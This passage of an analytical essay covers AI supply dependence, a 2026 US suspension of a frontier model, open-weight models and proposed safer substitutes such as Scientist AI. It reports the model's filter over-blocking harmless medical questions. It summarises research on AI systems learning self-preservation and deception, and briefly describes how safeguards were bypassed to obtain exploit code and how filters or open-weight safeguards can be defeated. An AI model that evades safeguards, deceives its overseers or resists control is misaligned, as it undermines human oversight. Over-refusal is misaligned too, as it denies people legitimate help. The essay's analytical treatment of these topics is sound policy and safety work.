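The largest programmes mainly pay for infrastructure. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed measures on chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, which it expects to involve about €422 billion of investment over ten years. It hopes to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could not depend on others for the technology that runs its hospitals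 and electricity grids. On 4 June Canada announced its AI for All strategy, which includes a public supercomputer by 2031 and aims to let Canadians build and adopt AI on Canadian terms (New Space Economy, 2026).

In both plans the problem is dependence, so offering more access would not solve it unless the offer also made supply more certain. Nine days after the Commission's announcement, the United States showed how uncertain that supply was.

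### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal involved two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

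Under American export law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans, though its older models stayed available.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and all could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with open weights. If so,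 attackers could already get everything the order withheld by downloading another model, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process. The company trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

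For foreign customers, this was the most worrying kind of failure of assured supply, because none of them had broken any terms. The 1974 closure of the uranium order book mostly affected fuel that customers would need years later, whereas this order stopped a service people were using that day. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers already had.

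The government's motive should affect how customers estimate p in future. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks the government may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. In that case, Washington was not testing its leverage over allies. But customers can still lose a service over an American safety dispute, and being better allies would not prevent the next one.

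Putting the servers in Europe would not have helped either, because the order applied to people by nationality and Anthropic had to obey it wherever its machines were. Only a copy of the weights controlled by someone else would have kept running.

### Who changed their plans

Foreign politicians reacted strongly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. Nolan quotes former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The European Commission objected that security measures should not discriminate against partners, Foo and Bayer reported for Reuters.

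Governments that changed course are harder to find. The European and Canadian plans came before the order, so it cannot have caused them. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that India's government did begin work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, to soften the effect of any future restrictions. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that others in India proposed a $5 billion annual fund or wider use of open models. But India was already paying companies to train national models, so the order at most sped up an existing policy.

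France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, and its German counterpart also changed vendors, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Agencies usually take longer than a few weeks to choose such a supplier, so they probably made these decisions before the order.

Europe's funding was also uncertain. The June order gave European politicians a stronger argument for the spending but no money for it. Nolan reports that the Commission had not confirmed how it would finance the €422 billion, and Shamir points out that the EU had scaled down its plans for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres.

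Shamir expected little short-term harm, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and still available, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. In the formula p × s − (1 − p) × L, p, the probability that supply continues, had fallen, but L, the loss if supply fails, was still low. The same order in five years could do far more damage. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to make Washington hesitate. Governments may therefore have wanted to stop relying on American models but lacked an alternative.

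Customers could move more quickly. Developers who had built products on Fable 5 told The Information that the withdrawal had made them more interested in open models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was trying two Chinese ones, but its chief executive gave cost as the reason. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), by mid-July Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Its users are unusually willing to switch and sensitive to price, so the ranking is weak evidence of what governments or large companies would do. The companies that switched adopted another supplier's model, and there is no sign that they began training their own.

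Pressure from American companies makes a long cut-off less likely. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the heads of Nvidia, Adobe and other technology firms pressed the administration to restore access. But the government kept the power to impose a long cut-off. After the models returned, Fortune (2026) described American policy as essentially a licensing regime for frontier AI, although the president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licences. Anthropic also promised officials more early access to its most advanced models so they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

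### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, two months before the order, Anthropic had itself limited who could use its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could exploit software flaws. It withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as capable. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing.

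The offer was meant to give defenders time, not to stop anyone from training a model. How much time it gave them depends on how far ahead the model was. Axios reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that China was roughly six months behind the United States at the frontier. Shamir reports that the EU received access about two months after the first American organisations. If a Chinese developer needed six months to match the model, the EU lost about a third of the head start.

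Foreign partners had to wait again in June, when the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some American organisations while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A foreign government that sees American organisations get access first twice in three months may conclude that it will get the strongest models late, and only with Washington's approval. Shamir argues that European leaders should have negotiated guaranteed early access, which would be the nearest equivalent of a long-term fuel contract. He also wants Europe to host more of the computing that American developers need, so that a cut-off would hurt both sides.

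### Weights that nobody can recall

Gomes argues that restricting access can make AI less safe if users have no supervised alternative. Someone who loses a monitored service may turn to a foreign provider with looser rules, or download a model and run it without monitoring. Many countries cannot train a model. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. For the rest, open weights are one of the few ways to run AI without depending on a foreign host.

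Gomes's evidence that users move in this way is mostly indirect. In a Gartner survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. But those were public tools, many of them hosted, and employees who break a workplace rule are a poor guide to how governments behave. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers evade controls on hardware. The June withdrawal is closer to what he describes, since some developers turned to open models, but most people who lost Fable 5 could use another hosted model.

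The main objection to open weights is that the supplier cannot correct a mistake after release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people in one evening and restore it with a better classifier. If somebody finds a dangerous use for Kimi K2.7, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but every existing copy will still work. Gomes accepts that users can strip out the safeguards, citing the UK AI Security Institute's finding that this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples.

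He would therefore move the safeguards into the chips, which would record or limit what they run, under an international body somewhat like the IAEA. That would not cover chips people already own. In the meantime, he thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more users under supervision, although people who want to avoid oversight would still leave. This is a good argument for giving ordinary businesses generous hosted access, but such access does less to stop the few people who want to misuse a model, whom suppliers worry about most.

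Distillation can also transfer a hosted model's capabilities to open models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the companies that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude, were among the five leading companies on OpenRouter in July. Whatever they learned from Claude's answers may now be in weights that anyone can download and alter, even though Anthropic never released Claude's weights.

By the summer of 2026, a customer who wanted to avoid a foreign host had a wide choice of open models. In *Has the AI race shifted*, Shao and Graylin (2026) listed GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among the leading Chinese open models in August. They wrote that a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash beat most top Western models and could run on cheaper hardware. The French company Mistral also publishes open weights, although Nolan reports that its models lag behind American ones.

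Customers who prefer an American model can download an open-weight model from OpenAI or Meta. These models can be useful without matching the best hosted ones. Axios notes that most corporate work does not need the smartest model, so a business can use a cheaper one for routine coding, summaries and customer service and pay for a premium model only for its hardest problems. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries.

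A downloaded model can serve as a reserve if hosted access is cut off, much like the IAEA's fuel bank but without conditions. In a hypothetical example, hosted access is worth 10 to a government, the chance that it lasts is 0.8, and the government's own programme is worth 6. If a cut-off would mean a loss of 15, the offer of access is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, and the government builds its own model. If an open model could take over most of the work, the loss might fall to 5. The offer would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and the government would accept it.

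Open weights could persuade some governments not to train their own models, but they would also reduce the supplier's leverage over those governments and give everyone else a model whose safeguards can be removed. Released weights become outdated, and although a publisher cannot take them back, it can stop releasing new ones. A government that relies on Kimi or DeepSeek for its next model therefore depends on a decision by a Chinese company and, ultimately, on Beijing.

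## Safer kinds of AI offered as substitutes

A supplier can also offer a different kind of system, designed to give customers most of the benefit of advanced AI with less of the danger. People can misuse a capable system, for example to attack computers or design a virus. An AI agent (a system that plans and acts to reach a goal) may also pursue goals that its developers never intended. A substitute that prevents one of these dangers may have no effect on the other.

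The main candidates are at very different stages.

| Substitute | What it leaves out | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Goals of its own | A design and a mathematical argument; its developers have proposed experiments to test the assumptions |
| Tool AI | The combination of autonomy, generality and high ability | A proposal, though many existing products fit the description |
| Narrow systems exempt from a treaty | Generality | The systems exist, but the treaty is only a draft |
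| Filtered general model | Answers on some dangerous subjects | On sale since June 2026, with measured costs |

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the way companies train AI could lead humans to lose control of it. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. Companies then reward them for results, which may teach them to deceive. The paper proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of AI agents or to build smarter AI more safely.

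*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which software would first rewrite the training text to separate claims from facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would learn as a fact only that the company said so, and would have to estimate for itself whether the product is safe. It should therefore learn to explain what people write instead of copying their aims.

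Training would also score the system, which the 2026 paper calls the Predictor, only on how well its predictions match a fixed set of data, not on what happens after someone uses the predictions. This matters because a system rewarded whenever its election forecasts came true could learn to publish forecasts that swing elections.

Finally, ordinary program code would check each answer before releasing it. The code would query the Predictor for the probability p of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, then compare the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 to 2 percent. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, a difference of about 0.7, so with a limit of 0.5 the code would withhold the answer.

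The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

Chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with similar training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many mutually consistent false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards harm. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both invented), the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

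Nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The step that rewrites the training text exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions.

Sceptics doubt that leaving goals out of an AI's training will stop it from developing them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects Scientist AI to fail in the same kinds of ways as agents. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden goal-seeking process could form inside the network. They reply that such a process would either show up in the reasoning the system has to state or require a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which training penalises. This is plausible, but only experiments can show whether the stated reasoning reveals enough to detect such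 a process.

### Tools and narrow systems

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) proposes stopping developers from building AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all to a high degree, and letting them build nearly everything else. The least worrying systems, according to its chapter on tool AI, *Engineering the future*, include a bidding program for auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go extremely well but does nothing else. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful but riskier.

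Aguirre also wants people to make the important decisions, and any autonomous part to come with a justified numerical estimate of its chance of failure, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. He hopes mathematical proofs can provide some guarantees of control, for example that a person can always switch a system off.

He thinks the world might lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at tools, but accepts that cures for diseases would take longer. Asked whether people can manage powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". His optimism also applied to systems about as capable as the best of early 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 already combines the three properties to a considerable degree. It is sold for everything from programming to financial analysis, and it works alone for longer than its predecessors.

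*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with a stricter limit, led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Article IV lets the treaty's technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director considers safe. An exempt project could exceed the ban's limit under supervision, unless the United States or China vetoed it. People could keep using existing AI.

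The draft shows why it is hard to permit narrow systems without helping general ones. It leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. At 40 percent use, such a cluster would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But the draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the same cluster could reach the same ability in just over two months. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods and allow only approved methods in larger runs. Otherwise, a method developed for a medical model could also reduce the computing needed for a general one.

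Customers may not want the narrow version, though. Anthropic tested several models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters for gene therapy. Its most capable general models beat specialised protein models, although it had not trained them for the task. Narrow models can still be excellent. In another project, a narrow model for identifying cells outperformed one published in *Science* that was 100 times its size, but a general agent, Mythos 5 (the less restricted version of Fable 5), had designed and trained it.

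The virus test also shows that a narrow system can be dangerous. The same predictions that help a gene therapist could help someone design a harmful virus. A treaty exemption for medicine would reduce the risk of uncontrollable AI much more than the risk of misuse.

### What filtering costs the customer

Fable 5 is the filtered version of Mythos 5. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

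That average hides large losses in some fields. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 and three other models on eight sets of medical questions. The table shows the results for the four text sets. The RareBench scores are how often a model's first diagnosis was right.

| Test | Requests blocked | Score if blocked answers count as wrong | Score on answered questions | Best score by another model |
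|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist examinations) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 99.4% | 0.4% | Too few to judge | 27.7% |

Difficulty does not explain most of the blocked MedQA questions, since the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 that Fable 5 got wrong or did not answer. The filter blocked nearly every case involving childhood metabolic disorders, about half of those in a set that included many autoimmune diseases, and none of the questions in the two radiology sets.

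The table overstates the loss for most users, because Okonkwo and colleagues got no answer to blocked questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically, but developers who connected their own software to the model had to turn the fallback on. Opus 4.8 got 95 percent of the MedQA questions right, so Fable 5 would probably have scored about 96 percent with the fallback.

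Other testers also found that the loss in performance depends heavily on the subject. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, scored Fable 5 at 75.1 percent on its overall index with the fallback and 74.9 percent without it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93 to 56 percent. The safeguards interfered with about 35 percent of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam.

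Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update narrowed the filter, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. The medical results above therefore no longer describe the current product. But Fable 5 still handed virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. It started a programme that gives verified biology professionals looser safeguards. Anthropic says a later version, Fable 5.1, also blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

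For an ordinary programmer or analyst, the filtered model is usually as good as the unfiltered one, and it costs the same per token. But most customers couldn't choose between them, because Anthropic sold the unfiltered model, Mythos 5, only to a small group. Their alternative was another company's model. GPT-5, for example, refused none of the rare-disease cases that Fable 5 blocked. It is hard for a company to maintain a filter alone if it drives away customers in biology, much as CFC substitutes were hard to sell until rules covered every producer.

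Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with classifiers added, so building it also meant building the dangerous version. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. Users may also find ways around them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a technique that bypassed every restriction, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

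### From predictor to agent

Someone could build an agent around a Scientist AI, even though the system would not contain a finished one. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. Suppose a company wants to double its sales, and the Predictor estimates a 0.4 chance of success for making a better product and a 0.7 chance for sabotaging a rival's computers. The program would choose sabotage, although the Predictor has no goals and gave honest estimates.

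Bengio and colleagues accept that people can use the Predictor in an agent. They reply that the goal would then be in program code that people can read and audit, rather than in a network where it might stay hidden. The Predictor would also serve as the guardrail and block actions likely to cause harm, including the sabotage in the example.

This answers the worry about hidden goals but not the one about misuse, because a person who controls the code can delete the guardrail. The 2026 paper excludes from its safety argument both deliberate misuse and agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. Under the separability test used for nuclear offers, someone turning the Predictor into an agent would need to add only a program, not special equipment. Writing a good program might take some skill, since an agent cannot check every plan. Ten options at each of six steps make a million plans,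 which would take almost twelve days to check at one per second. However, existing language models can suggest a few promising plans, so this obstacle may not last long.

Offering the Predictor as a hosted service would make it harder to misuse, because the supplier could keep the guardrail in place. Releasing its weights would lower c, the cost of building the dangerous kind of AI, for everyone.

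*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) challenges the use of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, arguing on mathematical grounds that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful model. For instance, a user might disguise a request so that decoding it takes more computing power than the filter has. The paper also questions why anyone would still use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI checking it were equally capable. One possible answer is that the agent does the work while the Scientist AI only assesses it. The theorem does not rule out a filter that stops most attacks, which may be enough to deter many people but not a determined government.

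### Would customers settle for predictions?

LawZero says its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, customers often pay for finished work rather than accurate answers. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. A predictor could judge whether each edit was likely to work, but someone would still have to make the edits.

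Drug design gives a closer comparison, because the agent and the people used similar specialised tools. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 chose where a protein should bind, ran the design software and recovered from errors without help, and did as well as skilled human operators or better. It says its experts worked about ten times faster on parts of the process when they used the model. These figures come from the seller and do not compare Mythos 5 with a non-agentic system of equal ability. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison in 2026.

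If customers do prefer finished work, a company selling a predictor will be under pressure to add the code that turns it into an agent. LawZero says its research already includes extending its system in this way. Its version would keep the guardrail, but a competitor's might not. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" built from the same parts, which would design devices and prove them safe, with ordinary software checking the proofs. This would be a more useful product and perhaps still a safe one, but it is as untested as Scientist AI.

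### Protective technology first

All of these substitutes apply a principle that Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) called differential technology development. A society may not be able to stop a risky technology, but it can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so it should speed up those that reduce risk, including safer substitutes such as clean energy, and slow down those that increase it.

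Whether attackers or defenders are ready first matters because people are exposed until the defence arrives. Suppose attackers will gain a new ability in four years and defenders need six years to prepare. Research that brings the defence forward by two years closes the gap. If the same research also brings the attackers' ability forward by a year, people are still exposed for a year. Scientist AI could have this side effect, since its designers hope it will help people build superintelligent systems. They expect it to make that work safer, but it may also speed the work up.

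Scher and colleagues think better defences cannot be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, as they may in computer security, attackers could strike before anyone repairs the vulnerable systems. Superintelligent AI might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for.

These objections apply more to defences than to substitutes. A customer satisfied with a narrow medical system has less reason to build a general one, whether or not anyone can defend against the general one. But a substitute has to satisfy every developer capable of building the dangerous kind, because a single exception may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The draft treaty therefore combines narrow systems with a ban instead of relying on their appeal. Scher and colleagues also suggest encouraging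 countries to join by offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.
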